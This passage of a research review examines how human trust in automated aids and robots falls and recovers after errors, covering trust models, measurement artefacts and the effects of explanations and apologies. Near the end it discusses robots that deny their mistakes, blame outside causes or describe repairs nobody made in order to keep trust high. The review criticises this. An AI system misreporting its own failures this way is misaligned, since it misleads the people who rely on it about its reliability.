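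In this model, a failure lowers trust only on the trial where it occurs, and a success on the next trial raises it. Trust can therefore decline over a session only through further failures. With weights of 20 and 50 and an aid that is right 90 percent of the time, trust eventually settles at about 0.78. An operator who begins at 0.95 will lose trust over many trials, but only in sudden drops after errors.

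A failure also lowers trust less when the operator has more experience with the automation. After 20 successes, the operator in the example has an α of 480 and a trust of 0.96, and a failure then lowers her trust by about 0.09 instead of 0.27. In the first-order equation, a fault of a given size lowers trust by the same amount however long the operator has used the automation.

The two models disagree about lasting faults for the same reason. Suppose the same operator has seen 100 successes when the aid develops a fault and begins to fail every other time. The beta model still counts all the old successes, so her trust is 0.81 after 20 more trials and eventually falls to 0.29. In Lee and Moray's equation, most of the loss would occur on the first trial. The beta model is probably too slow here. Guo and Yang assume that a robot's ability stays constant, so they did not design the model for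 a sudden change in reliability.

### How well the beta model fits

Guo and Yang tested the model on ratings from 39 people who worked with four simulated drones. Participants steered the drones with a joystick and searched the drones' images for threats, but could see only one task at a time. The drones warned of possible threats and were 70, 80 or 90 percent reliable. Participants rated their trust after each of 100 trials.

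The researchers predicted a person's trust from the other 38 people's data, that person's first ten ratings, and every tenth rating after that. The typical error (the root mean square error) was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 for a version of Lee and Moray's model and 0.139 for OPTIMo, another model of trust in robots. The differences were statistically significant.

The result supports the idea that trust changes on the trial where a failure happens, but it doesn't rule out a delayed loss. The beta model could have predicted the ratings best for other reasons, including the way its trust estimates become steadier with experience. Guo and Yang also changed the competing models so that all three used only the robot's performance history, which may have put the other models at a disadvantage. A direct test would be to add a delayed effect of failures to the beta model and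 check whether it predicted the ratings better.

The model fit some participants better than others. Guo and Yang sorted the participants into three types by the size of the model's prediction errors and by their average trust. Most were "Bayesian decision makers", whose trust followed the drones' performance and then settled. "Oscillators'" trust rose and fell throughout. "Disbelievers" trusted the drones very little from beginning to end, and four participants reported almost no trust.

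People are placed in the first type partly because the model's prediction error for them is small, so the model should describe them well. The type's name also does not show that they reasoned correctly, since giving failures more weight than successes can leave trust well below the aid's reliability. The types still matter to the dispute over whether trust falls at once or over time, because a disbeliever has hardly any trust to lose, and an oscillator's sudden drop after an error may be one of many swings that have little to do with the error.

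The model gives every failure the same weight, whether the drone missed an obvious threat or one that nobody could have seen. Guo and Yang mention that performance could have more levels than success and failure, and giving obvious errors a larger weight would be a natural extension. The experiments on easy and difficult errors suggest that this weight would differ between people and tasks.

*TIP* (2023) extends this approach from one person and one robot to teams of several people and several robots. Its model uses ideas from reputation systems, which let buyers judge sellers they have never dealt with. An operator could therefore lose trust in a robot because of an error that only a colleague saw. The weights and time constants estimated so far come from people supervising pumps and drones, and there is no reason to expect the same values for people using a chatbot.

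### When reliability itself rises or falls

In both models, trust can recover when an aid improves, but people do not always respond that way. The experiment described earlier, in which an aid's reliability rose from 50 to 100 percent, was one of two from 2024. In both experiments, participants saw an image of blue and orange squares for 1.2 seconds and had to say which colour covered more of it. The split was always 51 to 49, so the task was hard. An aid gave its recommendation first, and participants never learned whether they or the aid had been right. They rated their trust from 0 to 100 after every ten trials.

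In the first experiment, 53 people used an aid whose accuracy rose by ten percentage points every 50 trials, from 50 percent to 100 percent. Another 45 used one whose accuracy fell by the same steps. When the aid got worse, trust lagged behind the decline, rising a little before it fell. When the aid improved, trust still fell steadily. It did not rise even during the last 50 trials, when every recommendation was correct.

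In the second experiment, a new group of 49 people used an aid that started at 70 percent reliability, reached 100 percent after 150 trials and stayed there. This time, trust rose over the first 200 trials and then levelled off. The aid's higher starting reliability seems to have made the difference, though the researchers did not randomly assign people to the two groups.

The first experiment fits what Lee and See call hysteresis, a delayed response that depends on the direction of change. Someone who has watched an aid's accuracy fall from 100 percent to 80 may trust it more than someone who has watched it rise from 50 percent to 80. *Human Autonomy Teaming* proposes a model of this kind, in which trust depends on its previous level, on whether the system meets expectations, and on how long the system has performed well or badly. In this model, trust changes with each interaction rather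 than continuously over time. The model describes how low trust after a bad start could outlast the problem that caused it, which is harder to describe with a fixed r or a running count of successes.

Trust fell among people whose aid was getting worse, but this is weak evidence for a gradual decline in the strict sense, because the aid made about five more errors with each block of 50 trials. The results for people whose aid improved are more informative, because their trust kept falling while errors became rarer.

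Participants may have thought that even a very reliable aid was making many errors. Suppose a participant judges 70 percent of the images correctly on her own. She will disagree with a perfect aid on the other 30 percent, and without feedback each disagreement can look like the aid's mistake. As the aid's true reliability rises from 50 to 100 percent, its rate of agreement with her rises only from 50 to 70 percent. This makes the improvement hard to see, but it does not explain why trust fell.

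In both experiments, trust followed the aid's reliability more closely among participants with higher self-confidence. People who are sure of their own answers can use them to check the aid's. For example, an operator who has seen the soldier can tell that the detector is wrong. Few participants were probably that sure about an image that was 51 percent blue.

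## How measurement affects whether the fall looks sudden or slow

Researchers who report a sudden loss of trust have usually compared one rating before an error with one after it. Lee and Moray, whose experiments are the main evidence for a slower loss, took a rating after every run of a simulated plant, where some faults lasted several runs. Other researchers asked about trust only at the end of a session, or recorded what people did instead of asking them. These methods would give different results even if trust always fell in the same way.

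### When researchers ask about trust

Trust fell from 80 toward 40 in both invented operators, but faster in A than in B. By the first trial after the error, A had lost 30 points and B had lost 10. By the tenth, A had lost 40 and B had lost 38. A researcher who takes the next rating only at the tenth trial sees almost the same drop in both operators, and may report that both lost trust suddenly.

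A delay of three trials is enough to cause this mistake, because B has lost 23 points by then, more than half of the total. The first measurement after the error therefore has to come before the operator uses the aid again.

Robinette and Wagner (2015), in *The Effect of Robot Performance on Human-Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*, found a significant loss of trust after a robot failed once in a navigation task. This is good evidence that one failure can damage trust. But they measured the effect in a second round, so people could have lost trust at the moment of the failure or at any time before that round.

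A single rating at the end of a session is even less informative, because trust may have fallen and recovered by then. Desai, Kaniarasu and colleagues (2013), in *Impact of robot failures and feedback on real-time trust*, criticise such ratings because they hide changes during the session and can give too much weight to the first and last events.

*Factors That Affect Trust and Reliance On An Automated Aid* (Sanchez, 2006) shows how much the timing of errors can matter. In its experiment, 120 people drove a simulated farm vehicle for an hour with a system that warned them of deer. They could check for deer by pressing the space bar to look outside, but while looking they couldn't do a second task, keeping a drifting square inside a box. The system was right on about 95 percent of 240 fifteen-second events. Ten of its 11 errors were either all misses or all false alarms. Sanchez spread these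 ten errors over the whole hour for some participants and put them in the first or second half-hour for others.

Participants rated their trust once, at the end. Those who had seen the errors in the second half-hour gave lower ratings than the other two groups, although the system had made the same number of errors for everyone. One rating per person can't tell us which of two possible explanations is right. People who saw the errors early may have lost just as much trust and then regained it during the half-hour without errors. Or the late errors may have done more damage because they came after a perfect half-hour that had raised people's expectations.

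The rating scale can also distort the pattern. Suppose an operator's trust falls by 0.2 on each trial, from 5.4 to 3.6 on a seven-point scale, and she rounds to the nearest whole number. She answers 5 for the first five trials and 4 for the last five, so her ratings show a single sudden drop even though her trust fell gradually. A scale from 0 to 100 reduces this problem, provided people use more than a few favourite numbers.

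### Ten sudden falls can make one smooth curve

Frequent ratings on a fine scale can still mislead if the researcher averages them across people. Suppose ten operators each rate their trust in an aid at 80, and each then loses 50 points in a single step, but on a different trial. The average falls in ten steps of 5 points, so the sudden losses look gradual.

| Trial | Operators still at 80 | Operators at 30 | Average trust |
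|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 80 |
| 1 | 9 | 1 | 75 |
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 70 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 55 |
| 9 | 1 | 9 | 35 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 30 |

The average falls smoothly by five points a trial, although no single operator's trust fell that way and none ever rated the aid at 55. A time constant fitted to this average would describe how the ten falls were spread over the trials, not how fast any one operator changed her mind.

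Averaging across people can make sudden losses of trust look gradual, but only if people lose trust at different times. If an aid makes one obvious error on trial 20 and everyone reacts at once, the average drops at once too. But when an aid makes many errors, one operator may give up on it after the second and another after the seventh. With a faulty pump, one operator may recognise the fault on the first run and another on the fourth. The evidence for a gradual decline comes mainly from experiments of this kind, so it is the evidence most likely to have been distorted by averaging.

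An average can also misrepresent the size of a sudden loss. In the 2025 brick-fetching experiment, trust fell by about 20 points on average when a robot failed. It may have fallen by 20 points for all 30 participants, or by 60 for ten of them and not at all for the rest. People who think of machines as either perfect or useless should produce the second pattern.

Psychologists who study learning have known about this problem since at least 1956, when Estes warned that a group's average learning curve may not describe any of its members. If each member improves in a single step, but after a different amount of practice, the average rises gradually toward a plateau. Gallistel, Fairhurst and Balsam examined individual learning curves systematically in 2004 and argued that the change is often abrupt.

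Individual curves aren't always steps, though. Harris, a psychologist at the University of Sydney, analysed the trial-by-trial responses of individual rats in a conditioning experiment. The rats often took a while to start responding, but their response rate then rose fairly gradually. So the averaging argument is a reason to look at individual curves, but researchers can't use it to predict their shape.

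Trust researchers have looked at individuals, but mostly to answer other questions. In 1994, Lee and Moray plotted each participant's trust, self-confidence and use of the automation trial by trial to see when people switched to manual control. Guo and Yang came closer to the test Estes's argument would require when they predicted each person's ratings with competing models and sorted people into types. But neither pair checked whether a smooth average concealed sudden falls that happened on different trials for different people.

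In the farm-vehicle experiment, one group of ten younger adults used a warning system that worked perfectly for half an hour and then began to miss deer. Sanchez fitted a line to the results, in which the share of the group who looked outside while the system was silent rises from about 26 percent to about 67 percent over the second half-hour. That rise could occur if each person started checking regularly after a different miss, or if each person looked outside a little more often as the misses added up.

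### How a small loss of trust can change what an operator does

Recording choices instead of ratings creates a different difficulty, because operators choose by comparing the aid with themselves. Sanchez reports that most of Lee and Moray's participants used the automation on trials when their trust in it exceeded their self-confidence.

A smooth fall in trust can produce a sudden change in reliance. Suppose an operator uses an aid only while her trust in it exceeds her self-confidence, which stays at 62. Her trust starts at 80 and falls by four points a trial. After four trials, it is 64 and she still uses the aid. After the fifth, it is 60 and she switches the aid off. A researcher who saw only her choices would conclude that the fifth trial destroyed her trust, although it lowered her trust by the same four points as each earlier trial.

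Averaging operators' choices makes them even harder to interpret. If ten operators have the same smoothly falling trust but different levels of self-confidence, from 78 down to 42, they will switch off their aids one after another as trust drops below each operator's self-confidence. Each operator's behaviour changes suddenly, but the share of the group relying on the aid falls gradually. A researcher could therefore describe the loss as sudden or slow, depending on whether they looked at individual operators or the group.

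A sudden change in behaviour need not reflect a sudden change in what drives it. Harris found that a smooth learning curve, combined with a threshold that learning had to reach before a rat responded, fitted each rat's behaviour as well as a more flexible curve did. For an operator, the threshold would be self-confidence, which can itself change. If an operator spots a soldier that the detector missed, she may trust the detector ten points less and herself ten points more. The gap between her trust and her self-confidence then closes by 20 points, but only half of that change is lost trust.

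Some evidence suggests that people's trust in a machine depends on their own performance as well as the machine's. In *Effects of changing reliability on trust of robot systems*, Desai, Medvedev and colleagues (2012) found that drops in a robot's reliability affected people's trust and how often and when they switched between its levels of autonomy. But participants linked their trust more strongly to their own actions than to the robot's.

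It is also hard to know when trust has fallen below self-confidence, because an operator who rates both at 6 may not mean that she and the aid are equally good. Researchers could put both answers on the same scale by asking her how many of the next 100 cases she expects the aid to get right and how many she expects to get right herself.

People who report more trust in an aid can even act as if they trust it less. In the farm-vehicle experiment, adults aged 65 to 75 gave the warning system higher trust ratings than younger adults did, but were more likely to check its alarms. Across all participants, the correlation between trust ratings and how often people checked was only −.24. Sanchez also tested 20 young men with experience of farm vehicles. They checked more alarms than other young adults, yet their trust ratings were no different. Perhaps they checked more because they knew how serious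 a collision with a combine harvester can be.

### What an operator can see after she stops using an aid

The feedback between trust and use can make two operators' opinions of the same controller diverge, and it is stronger for some kinds of aid than for others. Lee and See use a classification that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published in 2000, which divides automation into four types according to whether it gathers information, analyses it, selects a decision or carries out an action. Operators can watch an aid that gathers information, such as one that marks possible targets on a screen, even if they ignore its marks, but they can watch an automatic pump controller work only if they let it run the pump. Aids that analyse information or recommend decisions could resemble either, depending on whether their output appears automatically or only on request.

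According to Lee and See, the feedback can also push people toward fully automatic or fully manual control. This affects how researchers should interpret a slow recovery. For example, two operators might both have a self-confidence of 60 and trust a pump controller at 80, until the same fault lowers one's trust to 65 and the other's to 55. The first still trusts the controller more than her own ability, so she keeps using it, sees it work and returns to 80. The second switches to manual control and stays at 55 because she sees nothing that should change her mind. Their average trust rises from 60 to 67.5, which looks like a partial recovery, even though one operator has recovered completely and the other hasn't recovered at all.

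In the farm-vehicle experiment, by contrast, distrust gave participants more chances to see that the warning light was right, because the light stayed on the screen and those who distrusted it looked outside more often. Among younger adults who saw ten misses in the first half-hour, the share who looked outside while the system was silent fell from about 74 percent to 45 percent during the next half-hour, when the system made no errors. Trust recovered much less among people who had seen false alarms. The share who checked the alarms fell only from about 68 percent to 60 percent, even though all of those alarms were correct.

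These figures are rough because they come from lines fitted to groups of ten, but they suggest that being able to watch an aid isn't always enough to restore reliance on it. Checking an alarm took less than a second on average, and people may have kept doing it because it was easy.

### Studies that measured more often

Desai and colleagues (2013) addressed the weaknesses of final ratings by studying trust while people worked with a robot. According to the grants database Grantome, the wider project developed a new way to measure an operator's trust in a robot in real time. Its researchers found that system failures had a "direct and immediate influence" on trust.

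That finding shows that people don't need several trials to start reacting, but it doesn't show that most of the loss of trust happens at once. Operator B also reacts immediately, yet only a quarter of her loss comes on the first trial.

Sanchez measured trust only once but recorded behaviour on all 240 events. He compared how many people checked the system just before and just after each error. He found no clear jump in checking after most errors, and concluded that reliance fell more gradually. Riley had also found in 1996 that people did not reduce their use of automation after each failure.

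The main exception was the first error after the perfect half-hour. Among younger adults, the share who checked the alarms rose by five in ten after the first miss and by three in ten after the first false alarm. When errors had begun early in the session, the first one had no consistent effect. This fits Wickens and Xu's argument that the first failure does the most damage when a long run of good performance has raised expectations.

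With ten people in each group, the jump could be partly chance. It is also odd, because someone who has just seen the system miss a deer has more reason to check when it is silent, yet only one more person did that. People may have reacted to the first error with general caution and only later worked out which of the system's signals to doubt. If so, the change would look sudden over the first few events and slow over the whole half-hour.

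Webb and Hunt (2026), in *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming*, argue that trust changes both continuously and in sudden jumps. They are responding to a 2024 proposal by Wildman and colleagues that researchers study sudden changes in trust after events such as a robot's mistake. Webb and Hunt agree that such changes matter, but add that trust also shifts as a robot moves closer or further away, as people learn more about the situation, and as they gain or lose control over the robot's goals.

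The continuous changes in trust that Webb and Hunt describe don't need an error to start them, unlike a loss of trust that begins with an error and spreads over the next several trials. Their account is therefore not a compromise between the two camps, although it looks like one. Webb and Hunt also offer a framework for managing trust, not measurements of how fast it falls.

Their argument does expose another weakness in studies of behaviour. They point out that the amount of trust a task requires can change during a mission. A firefighter may trust a robot enough to let it search an empty building, but not enough to let it decide whether to leave a target and help a civilian. If she takes over the controls at that point, her trust in the robot may not have changed.

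Webb and Hunt also discuss ways to estimate trust without interrupting people, such as tracking their eyes or measuring how closely their movements match the robot's. These methods could provide a measurement every second. Researchers would still have to show that a change in someone's gaze reflects a change in trust rather than, say, a harder task.

### An experiment that could separate the two claims

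A version of the soldier-detection task could test the rival claims directly. Before each photograph, the participant would choose whether her own answer or the detector's would count for payment. She would then look at the photograph, answer, rate her confidence, and see the detector's report and the correct answer. At the end of each trial, she would estimate how many of the next 100 photographs the detector would get right, and how many she would get right herself.

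The detector would make only one error, after a run of correct reports. For half of the participants, the computer would wait until the participant had correctly answered, with high confidence, that a photograph contained a soldier, and would then report "absent". For the other half, it would wait for a correct answer given with low confidence. Everyone would see the same kind of error, which would contradict a correct answer and cost the same amount of money. Everyone would also see the correct answer, so differences in whether participants noticed the error could not explain the results.

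Half of each group would read beforehand why the detector sometimes fails, and the other half would read an equally long text about something else. The researcher could then tell whether an error damages trust more when the case is easy, whether an explanation reduces the damage, and whether the explanation matters more for easy cases. Another group would see no error, to show how ratings change over time without one.

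Correct reports after an error may restore trust while a delayed loss is lowering it, which makes the loss harder to detect. One solution is to hide the detector's reports on the next five photographs from half of the participants in every group, and keep asking for ratings. These participants would receive no new evidence about the detector. If their trust kept falling, by more than any drift in a no-error group whose reports were also hidden, the decline would be gradual in the strict sense.

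A person's trust might combine both patterns, with one part of the loss happening immediately and another arriving later. For the participants who see no new reports, the researcher could describe this as:

loss after n ratings = S + G × (1 − rⁿ)

S is the immediate loss of trust, G is the total gradual loss, and r is the fraction of the remaining gradual loss that is still to come after each rating. Suppose one participant has S = 20, G = 20 and r = 0.8, and another has S = 0, G = 40 and r = 0.4. Both have lost 24 points at the first rating and will eventually lose 40. By the third rating, the first participant has lost about 30 points and the second about 37. Researchers therefore need more than one rating after the error to tell these two patterns apart.

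The researcher should fit these numbers to each person before averaging anything. The ratings should be lined up around the error, because the computer determines when it happens. Lining them up around each person's largest drop would be a mistake, since even random ratings would then seem to fall suddenly.

Participants' choices need a similar analysis. For learning experiments, Smith, Brown and colleagues developed a method that estimates a learning curve with 95 percent confidence bounds and finds the first trial from which researchers can be reasonably certain that a subject performs better than chance for the rest of the experiment. The software is available from MIT. A researcher could adapt the method to find when a participant stopped choosing the detector, then check whether the participant's trust had just fallen below their self-confidence.

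Asking for two estimates after every photograph might make people think harder about the detector. To check this, another group should make the same choices but give estimates only on every tenth photograph. If both groups' choices change at the same points, the extra questions probably had little effect on those choices.

The experiment would need many participants, because each one provides only one loss of trust to measure. The researcher couldn't solve this by making the detector fail repeatedly, because people may react less to later errors, as Lee and Moray's operators reacted most strongly to a fault when it was new.

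## Whether explaining an error prevents the loss of trust or repairs it

In the last of their three 2003 studies, Dzindolet and colleagues told some participants why the aid might make mistakes when looking for the camouflaged soldier. Unlike the others, these participants did not come to distrust a reliable aid after seeing it err, and they relied on it more.

This supports the idea that an obvious error damages trust partly because the operator can't explain it. But the explanation also increased trust and reliance when the aid did not deserve them, so explaining errors can cause misuse of a poor aid as well as prevent disuse of a good one. Suppose an operator gets 80 of 100 photographs right by herself. If an explanation persuades her to accept every report from an aid, she gains 10 correct answers when the aid gets 90 right but loses 20 when it gets 60 right.

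Explaining an error can both prevent the loss of trust and repair it, because knowing why an aid errs is different from knowing how often it errs. An operator who knows that the detector responds only to contrasts can explain fifty misses as easily as five. In contrast, participants in the second of the 2003 studies learned from continuous feedback how good the aid was, and they relied on the aid appropriately.

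A rise in trust alone therefore doesn't show that an explanation worked. A good explanation should make people rely more on an accurate aid and less on an inaccurate one, or rely on an aid more in the cases it handles well and less in others.

### Why a reason can protect trust

In the earlier Bayesian example, an operator saw her aid fail on an easy case. She should then have been only 31 percent sure that the aid was good if she assumed that the cases easy for her were also easy for the aid, but 75 percent sure if she assumed that a case's difficulty for humans did not affect how likely the aid was to fail. An explanation of how the aid works can move her from the first assumption to the second.

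A true explanation stops her from abandoning a good aid because of a mistaken idea about it. But if the explanation is false, and the cases that are easy for her are also easy for the aid, she remains 75 percent sure of the aid when she should be only 31 percent sure. After seeing only one error, she can't tell whether the explanation has helped or misled her.

An explanation can also tell the user where to expect the next error. This would fit the findings in Lee and See's review that a small unpredictable fault can harm trust more than a large constant one, and that people will rely on faulty automation if they know about the fault in advance.

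A detector's errors can be predictable too. Suppose it gets 90 of 100 photographs right, and all ten errors are among the 25 taken in deep shade. An operator who knows this can accept its reports on the other 75 and judge the shaded ones herself. If she gets 20 of those right, where the detector gets only 15, the total is 95 correct answers. If the ten errors were scattered at random, she could do no better than accept every report and get 90.

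Explaining when a detector makes errors helps a user only if she can recognise those conditions in time. For example, she can see that a photograph is in deep shade. If she has learned only that the detector "sometimes misreads an image", she can excuse its last error but can't anticipate the next one. Vague explanations like this seem the most likely to produce unwarranted trust.

*Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation* describes an experiment that varied predictability separately from reliability. A computer model identified letters with 60 or 90 percent reliability. In some blocks, it was more accurate with one letter than the other, and in others it was equally accurate with both. The researchers predicted that people who learned about this bias before seeing the model perform would calibrate their trust better. If they do, they should trust the model more on one letter than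 the other, a difference that a single rating of overall trust could easily fail to show.

### Explaining a malfunction in advance

The 2019 driving-simulator research mentioned earlier also tested advance explanations. In two experiments, people played a game on a tablet while a simulated automated car drove them along a motorway, and they rated their trust after each time the car overtook another vehicle. For some of them, the car malfunctioned halfway through. It gave a warning, slowed down and stopped at the side of the road, and they then briefly drove it themselves.

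In the second experiment, the researchers told about half of the 47 participants that glare and reflections from large white surfaces, such as the side of a truck, could disrupt the car's sensors and cause a malfunction. These participants also received detailed instructions about the emergency stop and experienced one during practice. The others learned only that the car would enter a safe mode if it malfunctioned.

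The table shows average trust on a scale from 1 to 7. The groups without a malfunction rated their trust at the same points in the drive.

| Experiment and group | Before the malfunction | Just after | Next rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, malfunction | 5.69 | 5.06 | 5.74 |
| First, no malfunction | 5.33 | 5.22 | 5.49 |
| Second, malfunction, not explained | 5.60 | 5.13 | 5.55 |
| Second, malfunction, explained in advance | 5.75 | 5.67 | 5.83 |
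| Second, no malfunction, no explanation | 5.98 | 6.09 | 6.11 |
| Second, no malfunction, explanation given | 5.73 | 5.61 | 5.93 |

Without an explanation, trust fell abruptly but only by about half a point, and it had recovered or nearly recovered by the next rating. This resembles the pattern for operator C in the table of invented ratings. With an advance explanation, trust fell by only 0.08, less than in the group that had the explanation but no malfunction, so the explanation seems to have prevented the loss.

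The groups were small, though, with 11 people in the malfunction group that got no explanation and 12 in the one that did. The researchers found a significant dip and recovery in the group without an explanation (p = 0.039, partial eta squared 0.36) but not in the group with one (p = 0.199, partial eta squared 0.15). They tested each group separately, and a significant result in only one does not establish that the two groups differ.

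The explained group had also practised an emergency stop, so the practice rather than the explanation could have protected their trust. But practice alone apparently wasn't enough in the first experiment. All 31 participants experienced a malfunction and an emergency stop during practice, without learning the reason, and trust still fell by 0.63 among those whose car later malfunctioned again. This compares people across two experiments, however, and a group given the explanation without the practice would settle which of the two protected trust.

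In this experiment, describing an automated car's faults to participants did not detectably lower their trust in it before the main drive. Trust averaged 5.19 among those who had received the explanation and 5.33 among the others, a difference that chance could easily produce.

It is less clear whether the explanation improved calibration. A driver who understood it should watch the road more closely when a white truck appears and relax a little when none is near, but the researchers measured trust by questionnaire and did not look for this change. The malfunction also had mild consequences, because the car detected the fault and stopped safely. If it had driven on towards the truck, the driver would have had much better reason to lose trust, and an explanation about reflections might have frightened her more than it reassured her.

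### When an aid announces its own limits

An aid can also warn of trouble case by case, by signaling low confidence or handing the task back. The first driving experiment gives some idea of how handing the task back affects trust. The car twice prompted participants to take over because it had reached a limit of its design, which is a planned event and not a malfunction. After the first request, trust dipped and then recovered. After the second, at the end of the drive, trust fell from 5.72 to 5.12 among participants whose car had not malfunctioned during the main drive, and it was 5.02 after the car had taken control again.

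That drop of 0.60 is about as large as the one after a malfunction in the same experiment, and it did not reverse. People lost trust in the car even though it had recognised its limit and told them. The researchers could not say whether repeated requests do lasting damage or whether trust would have recovered on a longer drive.

Some loss of trust may be worth accepting if an aid's warnings identify the cases it is more likely to get wrong. Suppose an aid gets 90 of 100 cases right and marks 20 as uncertain, including eight of its ten errors. An operator who is right 80 percent of the time can judge the marked cases herself and accept the aid's answers on the rest, and should get 94 right. But if the aid marks 20 cases at random, it is right on about 18 of them and she is right on about 16, so judging them herself lowers the total to about 88. An aid that marks the wrong cases as uncertain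 can make people rely on it less and do worse, even though it seems more honest.

### Explaining while the damage is happening

An explanation given during or after a bad event has to change an opinion that is already forming. Webb, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested such an explanation in *When Robots Say No*, with 38 people who played a firefighting game alongside a robot. Players could put out some fires alone but needed the robot for others. Halfway through, the robot did not come when a player called it. It was helping someone leave the building, but the player could not see this.

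The robot told half of the players "I'm busy" and told the other half that it could not come because it first had to help someone evacuate. It came back after 30 seconds, and the rest of the game was the same for everyone. Players rated their trust from 1 to 10 at nine points in the game.

| Average trust | "I'm busy" | With the reason |
|---|---|---|
| Before the refusal | 8.11 | 7.95 |
| At the refusal | 4.26 | 4.74 |
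| End of the game | 6.21 | 7.89 |

Trust fell abruptly and by similar amounts in both groups, but players who knew the reason regained about 98 percent of what they had lost, while the others regained about half. Webb and colleagues' test of the final ratings (p = 0.026) implies that a randomly chosen player with the explanation would give a higher rating than one without it about 71 percent of the time, counting ties as half.

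Webb and colleagues suggest that people react emotionally to a refusal at first and only later think about the reason. A simpler possibility is that players understood the reason but still gave low ratings because the robot was not going to help with this fire. They rated how much they trusted the robot "now", at the moment it refused.

The evidence that the explanation helped is much weaker in a longer questionnaire, which players completed before and after the game. Average scores fell from 70.6 to 64.2 without the reason and from 72.2 to 66.4 with it. The two falls differ by just 0.6 points, although Webb and colleagues emphasise that only the first was statistically significant. On individual questions, however, scores for the robot's integrity and for acting as part of the team rose among players who knew the reason and fell among those who did not.

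A refusal also differs from an obvious error. The robot could have helped but had a better use for its time, so a player who learned the reason had little cause to trust it less, and the full recovery of trust was probably justified. A detector that misses a soldier in plain view has shown that it can fail at its task, and a good reason for the miss does not make it better at finding the next one. To learn whether explanations help people calibrate their trust, the researchers would also have needed a robot with bad priorities that gave an equally good excuse.

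### Repairing trust after a failure

Researchers often borrow ideas about repairing trust in machines from research on relationships between people. For example, *Are you willing to forgive generative AI doctors?* presents repair as harder than building trust initially, because a violation can push trust below its starting level and cause negative emotions and a fear of further harm. This does not hold for every failure. After the malfunction in the first driving experiment, average trust was 5.06, almost the same as at the start of the drive (5.04), and one uneventful overtaking manoeuvre restored it.

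*How Terminology Affects Users' Responses to System Failures* draws on attribution theory, which concerns how people decide what caused an event. In this theory, a person's first judgement after a bad outcome can change when she learns more about the cause. The paper also describes four steps that researchers have recommended for restoring trust: acknowledge the violation, find its cause and admit fault, admit that it did harm, and accept responsibility for the consequences.

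An explanation is often part of an apology, so it is hard to tell which part restores trust. *Trust Development in Military and Civilian Human–Agent Teams* lists six possible parts of an apology: regret, an explanation, an acknowledgement of responsibility, an offer of repair, a promise not to repeat the error, and a request for forgiveness. Earlier research found that expressions of regret and explanations can each help people regain trust in a machine.

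Webb and colleagues review experiments with more mixed results. In one, Esterwood and Robert tried apologies, denials, promises and explanations with a robot that kept making mistakes, and none restored trust to its original level. In another, by Bai and Chen, a robot deviated from a person's directions, and the explanation that repaired trust best attributed the deviation to something outside the robot.

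That last result is a problem for anyone who wants trust to be accurate. If the cause really was external, such as a blocked corridor, the failure reveals little about the robot, and the operator is right to go on trusting it. But a robot can give the same excuse for its own mistakes, and people who cannot check the excuse will forgive those too.

### Messages after a failed delivery

Mangalindan, Kandikonda and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery*, compared four kinds of message shown after a robot failed. Participants imagined working in a hospital. On each of 60 trials, they either sent a robot to deliver medicine or steered it themselves, then did a counting task. The robot succeeded 75 percent of the time. When it failed, participants saw a short explanation, a long explanation, an apology with a promise, or a denial that the robot had made a mistake.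 The robot had a different name on each trial so that participants would not see one robot switch between kinds of message.

The researchers analysed data from 16 people with a statistical model in which trust is hidden and is always either high or low. The model infers changes in trust from the choices people make after each success, failure and message. It gave these probabilities for what happens to trust after a failure:

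| Message | High trust stays high | Low trust becomes high |
|---|---|---|
| Short explanation | 0.83 | 0 |
| Long explanation | 0.74 | 0.10 |
| Apology and promise | 0.67 | 0.04 |
| Denial | 0.88 | 0 |

These are fitted parameters, not measured changes in trust. Mangalindan and colleagues directly measured participants' choices and their ratings from 1 to 10 after each trial, and they report that the model's estimates of trust matched the ratings well.

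On these figures, denial was best at preventing a loss of trust, and a long explanation was best at restoring it, but the differences are uncertain. Sixteen people completed 960 trials in total, so even if they had sent the robot every time, they would have seen only about 240 failures, or 60 for each message. The model then divides those failures between people with high trust and people with low trust. These are too few cases to conclude safely that a denial (0.88) protects trust better than a short explanation (0.83). Every failure also came with a message, so the experiment cannot show whether any message was better than none.

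The long explanations did more than give a reason for the error. One blamed a smudge on the robot's cameras, then described a repair and promised that the error would not recur: "A staff member has cleaned the lens, so this won't happen again." Mangalindan and colleagues suggest that the details about the repair may have reassured people.

Good performance restored trust more often than any message did. After a successful delivery, low trust became high with a probability of 0.21, about twice the figure for the best message after a failure. At that rate, an operator would need three successes in a row for an even chance of regaining high trust. But operators with low trust sent the robot only about half the time, so they saw fewer successes. In the model, high trust even usually became low after a manual delivery, though this may only be because the model infers trust from operators' choices.

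### Higher trust and worse choices

Under the delivery experiment's scoring, people probably did better when their trust was not repaired. A successful robot delivery earned 50 points and a failed one lost 100, while a manual delivery always earned 30. A robot that succeeded 75 percent of the time earned an average of 12.5 points per delivery, and would have had to succeed about 87 percent of the time to match manual delivery.

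The researchers had asked participants to maximise their score, and the best way to do that was to make every delivery by hand. According to the model, people with high trust sent the robot on all simple deliveries and 91 percent of complex ones, which is misuse. People with low trust sent it on 51 percent of simple deliveries and 46 percent of complex ones, which was still too often but closer to the best policy. A message that kept trust high therefore kept people making the choice that lowered their score.

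Steering the robot took effort that the score didn't count, and some participants may reasonably have given up points to avoid it. They also had to learn from experience how often the robots failed. Neither fact makes the messages more useful. The robots kept succeeding 75 percent of the time regardless of the message, so participants who believed that the problem would not happen again judged the robots' reliability less accurately than before.

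Mangalindan and colleagues do not recommend denial when the robot is at fault, because it would then work by deceiving people. The same objection applies to a long explanation that describes a repair nobody has made. A message is honest only if it matches the robot's actual condition, but it may have the same effect on trust even if it doesn't.

*Trust Formation, Error Impact, and Repair in Human–AI Financial Advisory* warns that explanations can distract people or inflate misplaced confidence. It argues that after an error of competence, an explanation should state what the system cannot do and under what conditions, not just acknowledge the error. The delivery task shows how useful such an explanation could be. Suppose half of all deliveries involve several rooms, and the robot fails on half of those but never on deliveries to a single room. It would still succeed on 75 percent of deliveries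 overall.

One of the short explanations in the experiment, "I mixed up the room numbers", would not help a participant decide when to send this robot. If she learned that it mixes up room numbers only when it has several rooms to visit, she could use it for deliveries to one room and make the others by hand. She would average 40 points a delivery, compared with 30 if she always delivered by hand and 12.5 if she always sent the robot. Her overall trust in the robot might not rise, and a researcher who asked only how much she trusted it could conclude that the explanation had failed.
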